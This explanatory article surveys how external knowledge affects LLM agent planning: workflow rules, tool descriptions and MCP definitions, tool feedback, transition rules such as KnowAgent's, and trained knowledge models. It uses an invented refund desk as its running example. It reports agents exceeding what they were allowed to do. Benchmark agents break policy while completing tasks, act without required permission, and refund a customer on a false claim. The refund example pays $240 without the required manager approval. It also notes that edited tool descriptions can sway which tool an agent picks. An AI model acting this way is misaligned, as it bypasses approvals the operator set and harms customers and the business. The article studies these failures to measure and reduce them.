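# Knowledge-augmented LLM agents: how external rules, workflows and tool knowledge help or mislead planning

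## How LLM agents plan and what external knowledge adds

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a file, sees the result, and chooses again until it decides that the task is finished. Agents now write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. Their training often doesn't cover the details of a particular task, such as which step comes first, what a company's procedure requires, or how a certain tool behaves. External knowledge is task knowledge that people or programs supply to fill this gap. It can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but it can also have no effect or make the agent fail a task it would have completed without help.

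### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, shows the model its tools and files, executes the actions the model writes and returns the results. An action is usually a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The model's context is everything it can read at a given step: the instructions, the history of the run and any added knowledge.

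*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the repeating cycle of thought, action and observation that many agents still use. A thought is text the model writes for itself, perhaps to break down the goal or note what remains, and it doesn't affect the environment. An action is sent to the environment, which returns an observation. In the question-answering tests, the agent had three actions for working with Wikipedia. "Search" returned the opening sentences of a page, "lookup" found the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and "finish" submitted an answer. In a hand-labelled sample of failed runs, invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools. With the loop, that share fell to zero, but faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of failures, including runs that repeated the same thought and action.

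Planning, in this setting, means choosing the next action. An agent may write out a full plan first, but each result can change what should follow, so the plan still comes down to one choice at a time. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FlowBench*, a benchmark of 51 workplace scenarios, write that choice as a formula:

(aᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁, rᵢ₊₁) ← M_θ(Hᵢ, B)

At step i, the model M, with learned weights θ, takes the history Hᵢ and a knowledge base B as input. The history holds every user message, environment result, state, action and reply so far. The model outputs the next action a, the state s that the run moves into, and a reply r to the user. B contains the toolbox and knowledge of the workflow, which is the ordered steps, branches and conditions of the task. Without the workflow, the model can still choose an action, but it relies on θ alone.

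### Planning hallucination

People usually use the word "hallucination" for a false statement. Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *KnowAgent*, gave the name *planning hallucination* to the corresponding fault in action, and they offer two examples. One agent tries to look something up without having searched first. In the Wikipedia setting above, that call has no page to work on. Another agent tries to pick up an apple from a table without checking that there is a table, or an apple. The lookup breaks a rule about order, while the apple is a bet on the state of the world. (Their remedy was to write down which action may follow which, and to supply that list both as text and through training.)

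A planning hallucination is generally a planned action that is unnecessary, or that conflicts with the rules of the task or the state of the environment. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe three errors agents make when breaking a task into sub-steps: omitting a step, adding one unrelated to the goal, and putting the steps in the wrong order. They trace all three to a poor grasp of how the steps depend on each other. Extra steps take time and money, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) account for this in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* by defining the agent's objective as the reward for the task minus a weighted cost, which can include the number of calls, delay, fees and risk.

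### A refund desk, and four ways to teach it a rule

Consider a refund desk, an invented example rather than one from the literature. An agent answers the customers of an online shop with three tools. The tool find_order returns the item, its price and its delivery date. The tool request_approval sends a proposed refund to a manager and returns yes or no. The tool issue_refund takes an order number and an amount, and pays at once. The shop has three rules:

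1. Find the order first.
2. Refund only within 30 days of delivery.
3. Get approval for any refund above $200.

A customer wants a refund for a $240 coffee machine that arrived 12 days ago. The agent plans to call find_order, then issue_refund for $240, then send a polite message. Each call is well formed, the order exists and the delivery date is recent enough, but the plan breaks rule 3 because it doesn't call request_approval between find_order and issue_refund. If the agent had copied the order number and price from the customer's message and gone straight to issue_refund, it would also have broken rule 1, and it would have had no delivery date to check against rule 2.

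Xiao and colleagues divide workflow knowledge into the order of steps, the conditions on them, and the use of tools and data. Rule 1 is about order, and rules 2 and 3 are conditions. The fact that issue_refund pays at once is knowledge about a tool. A capable model could probably guess that it should find an order before refunding it. It cannot guess the $200, because the shop simply picked that number, so outside knowledge is hardest to replace for conditions like this.

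The same rule can reach the agent by four routes.

| Route | The $200 rule in that form | What the shop does if the limit becomes $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | A sentence in the agent's instructions | Edits the sentence |
| Training data | Past runs in which approval comes before every large refund | Collects new runs and trains the model again |
| A structure that the agent or harness searches | A graph with a link from request_approval to issue_refund, labelled "above $200" | Edits the label |
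| A program that runs or checks the actions | A check inside issue_refund that returns an error when no approval is on file | Edits the code |

Text is the easiest form to write, but it takes up context, and Xu and colleagues point out that including every tool's documentation becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. This has led to interest in structures from which a harness fetches only the relevant part. The check in the code blocks unapproved calls to issue_refund, which the model can still make when the rule is only in text, training data or a graph it reads.

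Real systems combine these routes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates retail and airline desks much like this one. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the baggage allowances exist only in the written policy, and the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gives an idea of the most that the right knowledge could add. It turns 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations in which an agent must, for example, get a walker paid for and delivered without sharing records that the patient has not agreed to share. A run earns a strict pass only if it reaches every required outcome and breaks no rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 could not reliably find a safe plan, but they could carry one out when given it. A verified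 route through each case raised Gemini's strict-pass rate from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%.

A verified route nearly gives away the answer to one case, but most external knowledge is more general. All the agents in BABA-Bench could already read 15 general playbooks, including one on when to obtain consent. Agents opened that playbook in 76% of runs. They still acted without a necessary permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they did not open it. The comparison is observational, but the small gap suggests that having a rule in context does not ensure that an agent obeys it.

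### Success, compliance and consistency

The simplest measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal. Compliance is stricter because every action in the run must follow the procedure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference. Task completion depends only on the final state, whereas policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorized and that the task's fixed conditions held wherever they applied.

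Many benchmarks evaluate only the outcome of a run. Yao and colleagues score a τ-bench run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. They note that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids. Similarly, in the coffee machine example, if the manager would have said yes anyway, the orders database ends up correct, and a grader that checks only the database counts the run as a success.

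Even strong models often break rules while completing a task. In Vasudevan and colleagues' tests of 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a rule along the way. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra completed fewer cases (53.9%) but broke a rule in just 14% of them, against 36% for Opus 5, a difference that ranking by outcomes alone would hide. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such results "corrupt success" and reports a share of about 27% for GPT-5. Newer models seem to break fewer rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on customer-service tasks and found markedly fewer violations among the most recent ones, as judged by another LLM.

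An agent that solves a task today may also fail it tomorrow, since the model generates its text with some randomness and small differences early in a run can grow. For this τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that all k repeated runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimates are

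pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10, or 0.6, and a pass@2 of 1. The lenient measure suits work where someone can test several attempts and keep the best, as with code. At a refund desk the money leaves on the first attempt.

In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but had only about a 25% chance of solving a task in all eight runs (pass^8). If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been around 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. More recent models can score the same on single runs but differ on repeats. In BABA-Bench, Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tie at a 52.5% strict-pass rate, but Opus 5 passed all three runs in 27.7% of the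 cases and Grok 4.6 in 38.3%. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one score and found only small improvements over 24 months of model releases.

### How errors compound over a long task

Consider a 20-step task in which every step must be right and the steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^20, or about 82%, though it falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate on the 20-step task, which is the usual argument for helping an agent with each choice.

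Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives a useful baseline for a long task but a poor forecast. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with jobs on simulated web services, given singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain's grader checks only the last job and the earlier ones its result depends on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early jobs in one simulated world tends to handle the later ones.

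Mistakes within a run are correlated. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a right one, and agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step also declines, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The outcome of a run therefore depends heavily on the first mistake.

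That mistake tends to happen early and to be a planning mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common errors in the runs they studied, but these mostly followed from an earlier error. The errors that started a failure were mainly in reasoning and planning. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 56 of those runs the fault was in a plan or a policy, so returning to an earlier checkpoint would only have repeated it. This seems a better argument for external knowledge than the multiplication, because retrying does little for an agent that does not know about the $200 limit.

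### Gains and regressions

Added knowledge can correct some plans and spoil others, and an average hides this. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents on the same office tasks with and without skills, which are folders of reusable instructions an agent can load, and compared the results task by task. A gain is a task the agent passes only with the added knowledge, and a regression is a task it passes only without it. Tasks that fail both ways are residual failures, and tasks that pass both ways are retained. The net effect is gains minus regressions.

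Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks unaided and 62 with a manual. The manual may have fixed 12 tasks and broken none, or fixed 20 and broken 8. If the tasks are customer questions, the second case means that eight customers who used to get correct answers now get wrong ones. Across all their comparisons, Tank and Nama counted 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. On one set of questions about US Treasury documents, the skill library with the fewest gains (10) performed best because it broke only 2 tasks, while the one with the most gains (12) broke 7.

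Some of these flips are due to chance. If an agent that solves every task in 80% of attempts is compared with itself on 100 tasks, about 16 tasks will look like gains and another 16 like regressions (0.2 × 0.8 in each direction). Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, so their gross counts surely include flips of this kind. Chance does not push the net effect in either direction, which is one reason to report it alongside the two counts. Tank and Nama use the McNemar test to check whether the split between gains and regressions is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. The 20 against 8 split for the imaginary manual above gives a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same test more strictly, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on every repeat.

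## Tool descriptions and tool feedback

The most common piece of external knowledge is the tool definition. A model normally cannot read a tool's code, so it chooses tools and fills in their arguments using a short definition that the harness places in its context. The definition contains a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which are required. Some definitions add usage notes, such as when to call another tool first. After a call, the result or error message gives the agent more information, and a well-designed message can replace some of the written instructions.

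### A vague and a precise refund tool

A developer at the refund desk could define issue_refund in either of these ways:

| Part | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Handles refunds. | Pays a refund to the customer's original payment method at once. Nobody can reverse it. |
| Order argument | id (text) | order_number (text): the number that find_order returns, such as A-1182 |
| Amount argument | amount (number) | amount_usd (number): in dollars, above 0 and no higher than the item's price |
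| Usage notes | None | Call find_order first. Refund only within 30 days of delivery. Above $200, call request_approval first and continue only if it returns yes. |
| Result | Not described | A refund number, or an error naming the condition that failed |

If a tool that issues refunds is described only as "Handles refunds", an agent might think it looks up a refund's status. The agent might then call it for a customer who only wants to know where their money is, and refund them twice. An argument named "id" could be an order number or a customer number. If the tool counts in cents, an agent that enters 240 to refund a $240 coffee machine will refund only $2.40.

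Software can check a call against a schema, but the $2.40 refund would pass because 240 is a valid number. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave an agent the same tool rules either as prose or as a formal schema. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not valid, unhelpful ones. This is weak evidence, since they tested one very small model that solved none of the tasks in any condition.

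### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, proposed by Anthropic, that lets agents use tools from many providers through one interface. A provider runs an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. The harness sends the server a "tools/list" request and receives their definitions, which it usually copies into the model's context. When the model writes a call, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the server in a "tools/call" request, and the server returns the result.

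The current revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the fields of a tool definition, including the name, description, input schema and an optional output schema. MCP doesn't standardise the quality of their contents, so both versions of issue_refund would be acceptable. Tool names only have to be distinct within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search".

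MCP also does not specify how much of this material the model should read. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that existing systems usually put full schemas and tool outputs into the context, although some harnesses let the agent search for the tools it needs.

### How a definition steers the choice of tool

Many MCP tools do the same job, and small differences between their definitions can decide which one an agent calls. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, collected definitions of 367,174 tools and found 169 called send_email, with 78 different sets of arguments. In a controlled experiment, they then gave each of five recent models a request and two, three or five equivalent tools whose definitions differed in only one respect: server name, tool name, description or schema.

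Models often prefer whichever tool comes first in the list, so Li and colleagues varied the order and estimated its effect separately:

Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common version of the part under test (for descriptions, the fuller version) and 0 if it has the other. β measures the effect of having that version, and γᵢ the effect of position i. All else equal, the odds of choosing a tool with that version over one without it are e^β to 1. Among the estimates that differed clearly from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names, or odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the favoured version.

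The name of a single argument could change which tool the models chose. When one of two email tools named its recipient argument "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time. When the argument was named "receiver", they chose it 35–51% of the time, close to an even split. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like an internal identifier, whereas the request contained an email address. The models seem to compare a tool's schema with the request before calling it. When a request included a person to copy in and only one tool had an argument for that, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second.

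Descriptions that explained a tool's arguments also helped, with 21 of 30 estimates clearly positive and none clearly negative. Li and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and a model that reasons before each call may be less sensitive to such details.

Some of this sensitivity may fade with newer models. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same tools under a different schema, for example with several tools merged into one. Several older models picked the right action but wrote it in the original format, so the call failed. Two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B almost never failed this way.

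### Defects in published descriptions

For *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and had an LLM compare the tool descriptions with the code behind them. They sorted the problems into 18 kinds under four headings. To measure how the descriptions affect tool selection, they wrote good and poor versions for 10 servers, changing one quality at a time, and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per server.

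| Quality | Most common defect | Cases found | Gain in selection rate from a good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool is for and when to use it | Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy: the text matches the code | Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 | 8.8 points |
| Completeness: arguments, results and side effects | No description of the returned value | 3,093 | 5.9 points |
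| Conciseness: no clutter | Irrelevant details | 2,904 | 1.5 points |

For functionality, the gain was from 6.2% to 17.8%. Completeness added 8.3 points for the most detailed user requests and 3.6 for the briefest. Wang and colleagues then took 10 groups, each with five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

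Repeated tool names are less of a problem than they seem, since an agent can only confuse two tools called read_file if it has both. The 72% measures which server the agent chooses, not whether it then does the work correctly. An agent can also choose a tool merely because its description sounds better. Faghih, Wang and colleagues greatly increased how often models used some tools just by editing their descriptions (*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*).

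*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured task success. It describes a finance assistant whose price-history tool had a description that mentioned a start and an end but didn't name those arguments or give a date format. When users asked about a particular month, the model used a broader setting instead and fetched several years of prices. Explicit start_date and end_date arguments in the form yyyy-mm-dd fixed the problem.

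Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tool descriptions and found that 97.1% had at least one defect and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear. When an LLM filled in everything that was missing, the median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps and results got worse in about one case in six. Shorter versions often worked as well as the full ones, and removing the examples made no significant difference. The researchers found no combination of parts that was best for every model and subject. Fuller descriptions therefore seem worth testing on the agent that will use them, especially where extra steps are expensive.

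### AT-AT: improving tools from records of their use

The people who maintain a shared tool usually can't change the agents that call it, but they can change the tool. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, a project at Netflix, automate this using traces, which are records of past runs together with their scores. The method has four steps:

1. Collect traces of agents attempting a set of training tasks, or take them from the logs of a working system.
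2. Give a coding agent the traces and the source of the tools. Its instructions are to fix general defects and not to write in the answers to particular tasks.
3. The coding agent looks for places where the tools got in the way, such as an unclear purpose or a result the agent couldn't act on. It edits the descriptions and, if allowed, the code.
4. A program checks that the edited files still run and that nothing else has changed. If the check fails, the coding agent tries again, up to five attempts in all.

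Claude Opus 4.7 edited the tools, and GPT-4.1 used them as the customer-service agent. The tests covered new tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with 30 attempts per task.

| Domain | Original tools | Descriptions and code edited | Descriptions only edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

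Only the 7.25-point gain in telecom was statistically significant. The drops in retail could be due to chance. A competing method that left the retail tools unchanged still scored 0.9 points below the original. An LLM's review of the failed runs suggested that better tool code could have fixed failures in only about 3% of retail runs, compared with 9% in telecom.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, the telecom score rose to 47.6%, but each test conversation cost about 2.6 times as much. More worryingly for a shared tool, the gains did not clearly carry over to other agents. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different models as the customer-service agent, no domain's score changed significantly, and telecom's fell slightly.

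The method also slightly improved scores on two coding benchmarks, from 49.3% to 51.4% on TerminalBench-2 and from 75.6% to 77.2% on TBLite. On three of Netflix's own MCP servers, editing only the descriptions reduced tool calls by 24–33%. One server's agent passed 8 of 11 test tasks instead of 6, and the pass rates on the other two did not change. These tests are too small to show much about success rates, but getting the same result with fewer calls is still useful.

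### When a tool's feedback replaces instructions

One airline task shows why editing a tool's code can help. A customer claimed to have booked a flight 10 hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The edited lookup tool returned the time since booking, about 321 hours, with a note that the booking was outside the 24-hour window, and the agent refused the refund. With only the descriptions edited, the tool returned just the booking date. The agent could have calculated the time since booking, because the policy in its context gave the current time, but it accepted the customer's claim and issued the refund.

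Error messages can supply a missing rule in the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. The specification recommends that harnesses pass execution errors to the model so it can correct the call. The MCP proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, now final, reclassified invalid arguments as execution errors for the same reason.

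Suppose the refund agent has never read the $200 rule and tries to refund the coffee machine. If issue_refund returns "error 400", the agent may retry the same call or give up. A more useful message would be "Not paid: refunds above $200 need approval. Call request_approval for order A-1182, then try again." The agent can then complete the task correctly, and the rule takes up no context in conversations about cheaper items.

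If tools give feedback this good, written guidance might add little. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) explored this in *When Skills Don't Help* by re-analysing 180 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 long technical tasks from one field, three times with each of four amounts of documentation. The smallest, at 591 tokens (words or pieces of words), contained little more than the tool definitions, and the largest was 36,001 tokens. In every condition, the tools checked each call against a strict schema and returned structured results, and the agent could quickly test whether its answer was right.

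Success rose from 77.8% to 82.2%, 84.4% and 86.7% as documentation increased, but the total gain of 8.9 points was not statistically significant. Chacko and colleagues propose that written guidance matters less as feedback becomes more consistent, more structured and faster, because the agent can discover its mistakes by acting.

The data are compatible with this idea but hardly establish it. Success rose with every increase in documentation, but the 95% confidence interval for the total gain runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the true effect could be a large benefit or none. Reliably detecting a true gain of 8.9 points would take roughly 285 runs per condition, and the study had 45. The agent also solved most tasks without help, which left little room for improvement. Most importantly, every run used the same strict tools, and only a comparison with looser ones could show whether feedback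 was why the documentation added so little. The result also comes from one model in one field.

The AT-AT experiments come closer to such a comparison. In airline and telecom, edits that could change what tools returned did better than edits to descriptions. However, the comparison is confounded because the description-only version also began without the traces in its first message, although it could still open them as files.

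Feedback also has to arrive before any harm is done. Without a check before the payment, issue_refund pays the $240 and returns a refund number, which looks to the agent like confirmation that it acted correctly. Some rules are hard for any tool to check, such as a requirement that the customer has agreed to a replacement. Chacko and colleagues predict that written knowledge should still help with conventions like this, which the environment cannot supply.

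## Action rules given as text or training data

A tool definition describes a single tool, perhaps with a note about what to call first, while an action rule specifies which actions may follow a given action or under what condition the agent may take one. A developer can put such rules in the agent's context, use them to prepare its training data, or both. KnowAgent (Zhu et al., 2024) did both, and several later systems use it as a baseline.

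### Transition rules in KnowAgent

KnowAgent starts from a set of actions and a set of rules of the form aᵢ → aⱼ, which permit action aⱼ after action aᵢ. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent has four actions. Lookup and Finish work as in ReAct, Retrieve opens the article on a named subject, and Search queries the Bing search engine. Zhu and colleagues write the rule for Search as "Search: (Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish)", so after a search the agent may search again, retrieve an article, look up a keyword or finish.

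The same four actions are allowed after Retrieve and Lookup. The rules allow only Search or Retrieve as the first action and list none after Finish. They therefore forbid very little, though agents do sometimes start with Lookup. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a ReAct agent did so, got an error and eventually answered "not possible".

The rules are more restrictive in ALFWorld, a text-simulation benchmark of household tasks such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. The agent must go to a cabinet before opening it, and open a closed cabinet before taking anything out. Each of the six task types has its own list of rules.

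The refund desk's rules could look like this, with Finish as the closing message to the customer:

- Start: (find_order, Finish)
- find_order: (find_order, request_approval, issue_refund, Finish)
- request_approval: (issue_refund, Finish)
- issue_refund: (Finish)
- Finish:

This list captures rule 1, because every path to issue_refund passes through find_order. But it can't represent the 30-day or $200 conditions. It allows an agent to go directly from find_order to issue_refund, so the agent can refund the $240 coffee machine without approval. Removing that link would send every refund to the manager, even one for $15. The list also doesn't include the manager's answer, so it allows a refund after a "no".

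Zhu and colleagues convert the rules to text and put them in the prompt with a definition of each action, instructions for using the rules, and example runs. Before each thought, the model writes the path it has taken so far, such as "Start->find_order[A-1182]". With H for the history, P for the path, T for the thought and A for the action, each step has the probability

p(Pₜ, Tₜ, Aₜ | Hₜ) = p(Pₜ | Hₜ) · p(Tₜ | Hₜ, Pₜ) · p(Aₜ | Hₜ, Pₜ, Tₜ)

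ReAct writes only a thought and an action. Writing the path as well repeats the latest action just before the model chooses the next one, which should make it easier to apply the right line of the rules. No program checks that the choice follows them.

### Training on filtered runs

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, which means adjusting its weights with further training, on runs it had produced itself:

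1. The model attempts a set of training tasks with the rules in its prompt.
2. A filter keeps the runs that ended correctly. On HotpotQA, it also discards runs with invalid or badly ordered actions.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the runs that remain.
4. The new model attempts the same tasks. If both rounds produced a good run of a task, a merging step keeps the shorter one. Training then continues on the merged set.

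The loop needs little data. On HotpotQA, it used fewer than 300 of the model's own correct runs per round. FireAct, a competing method without action rules, trained on 500 runs from stronger models.

Keeping the shorter run makes sense when the extra steps are waste, but it can be harmful when a step exists only for compliance. Suppose the refund agent handles the coffee machine case twice, once with the manager's approval and once without, and the manager would have agreed. Both runs leave the database in the same state and follow the transition rules. The merging step would keep the run without approval, and training would teach the agent to skip approval.

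Another problem is that the published algorithm repeats the loop until the model's score on the test set stops improving by more than a small threshold. This lets test results influence training, which tends to make the final score too high. A separate validation set would avoid this. However, the paper's appendix fixes the number of rounds at two, and Zhu and colleagues report that scores kept rising slightly up to four rounds. They evidently didn't stop at the best test score, so any inflation is probably small, but the paper doesn't explain how they chose two.

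### Results on the models of 2024

Zhu and colleagues tested KnowAgent with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in familiar settings ("seen") and 134 in new ones ("unseen"). The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
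| Llama-2-13b | ReAct | 24.2 | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-13b | Rules in the prompt, no training | Not reported | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | FireAct | 38.3 | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-2-13b | KnowAgent with training | 39.3 | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| Llama-2-70b | FireAct | 48.0 | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Llama-2-70b | KnowAgent with training | 48.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% |

On the 13b model, the prompt alone more than doubled success on seen tasks and nearly quadrupled it on unseen ones. That prompt also introduced the written path, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. With the 70b model, KnowAgent only tied with FireAct, solving one more unseen task and one fewer seen task. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, the 70b model did worse with KnowAgent (37.8 against 44.6), which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its longer and more complex context.

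An ablation that removed the rules gives better evidence that they help. Without them, the Llama 2 models scored lower on HotpotQA in every round of training, and the gap widened with more rounds. Zhu and colleagues think the rules lead to better runs, which make better training data.

The rules also reduced planning hallucinations. On HotpotQA with the 13b model, 2.1% of ReAct's actions were invalid and 3.5% were out of order, compared with 0.35% and 1.2% for KnowAgent. These errors were already rare, so removing them can explain only part of the 15-point gain in F1. FireAct gained 14 points from training alone. When GPT-4 wrote the rules instead of people, the 13b model scored only 25.7 on HotpotQA, but its ALFWorld result barely changed.

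### The World Knowledge Model

KnowAgent's rules are the same for every task of a given type. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, trained a second model to write knowledge for the particular task at hand. It supplies two kinds:

- Task knowledge comes before the first action. For a task about a clean egg, it might suggest that the egg is probably in the fridge and list the main steps.
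- State knowledge comes at every step. It summarises what the agent has done, what it is holding and what remains.

To produce the task knowledge for training, the researchers first fine-tuned an agent on expert runs and let it attempt the training tasks again. The base model then compared each expert run with the agent's attempt and wrote down the knowledge a better plan would have required. For the state knowledge, it summarised the situation at every step of the expert runs, and each summary was stored in a database with the actions before and after it. The agent and the knowledge model are each a small set of additional weights on the same base model.

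During a task, the agent reads the task knowledge as text, but it never sees the state knowledge. Instead, the harness uses the current summary to search the database for similar situations that followed the same previous action, and counts which actions the experts took next. It then combines those shares with the agent's own probabilities and picks the action α with the highest value of

γ · p_agent(α) + (1 − γ) · p_know(α)

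where γ, between 0.4 and 0.7 in the experiments, sets the weight of the agent's own judgement. Suppose the refund agent gives issue_refund a probability of 0.6 and request_approval 0.4, but in similar past cases request_approval came next 90% of the time. With γ at 0.5, issue_refund gets 0.35 and request_approval 0.65, so the agent asks the manager. The database works like a transition table that depends on the situation and tilts the choice without dictating it.

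Qiao and colleagues tested the method with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). It beat the best competing method in every comparison, by 1.1 to 5.4 points. On unseen ALFWorld tasks with Mistral-7B, it succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% for KnowAgent, and 29.9% of its runs contained an invalid action, compared with 44.8% of KnowAgent's. The extra steps made each task take about 2.5 times as long.

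The task knowledge helped more than the state knowledge, which helped mainly on seen tasks. Adding the state summaries to the agent's context as text made it perform worse than an agent with no state knowledge. Accurate text can evidently distract an agent, at least one built on a small model.

Task knowledge from a small model can also help a larger agent. Knowledge from Mistral-7B raised GPT-4's success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 38.1% to 47.0%. *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) built on this by training only the planner, an 8-billion-parameter model. The planner wrote several short plans for each training task, and an agent tried each plan five times. The planner then learned to prefer the plans that led to the most success. Its plans raised GPT-4o's success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 83.6% to 93.3%, with no change to GPT-4o.

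The position of the plan also mattered. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, one fine-tuned Llama agent scored 81.3 on unseen ALFWorld tasks when the plan was in its instructions, but 25.4 when the plan was inserted into its thoughts.

### Later tests of trained agents

By 2025, better ways of training agents without external knowledge had mostly erased the advantage of KnowAgent and the World Knowledge Model. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared both on Llama-3.1-8B with ETO, which trains an agent on successful and failed runs but gives it no added knowledge. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, ETO succeeded 78.4% of the time, the World Knowledge Model 77.6% and KnowAgent 75.4%. ETO's lead was one task over the World Knowledge Model and four over KnowAgent, which is effectively a tie. On the much smaller Gemma-2B, both knowledge methods were still slightly ahead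 of ETO.

The same study introduced KnowSelf, an agent that requests knowledge only when it needs it. Its training steps fall into three groups. If the model picks the right action at once, it gets no help. If it corrects itself on a second attempt, it learns to reflect at such points. If it fails twice, it learns to write a marker that makes the harness fetch a piece of knowledge. KnowSelf used knowledge at 15% of its steps and succeeded 84.3% of the time. A version that received knowledge at every step did worse.

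Trained-in rules also transferred poorly. When the researchers trained agents on three types of ALFWorld task and tested them on the other three, KnowAgent solved none. ETO did hardly better, solving 5.9% of one type and none of the others, so the cause is more likely training on a narrow set of runs than the rules themselves. A rule in the prompt doesn't have this problem, since a developer can replace it for a new task without training anything.

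### RPMS: rules tied to a tracked state

A more recent system, RPMS, returns to rules in the prompt and adds what a transition table lacks, which is a record of the current situation. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, divide the rules into three tiers:

1. Universal rules apply anywhere. For example, an agent whose action keeps failing should try a different one.
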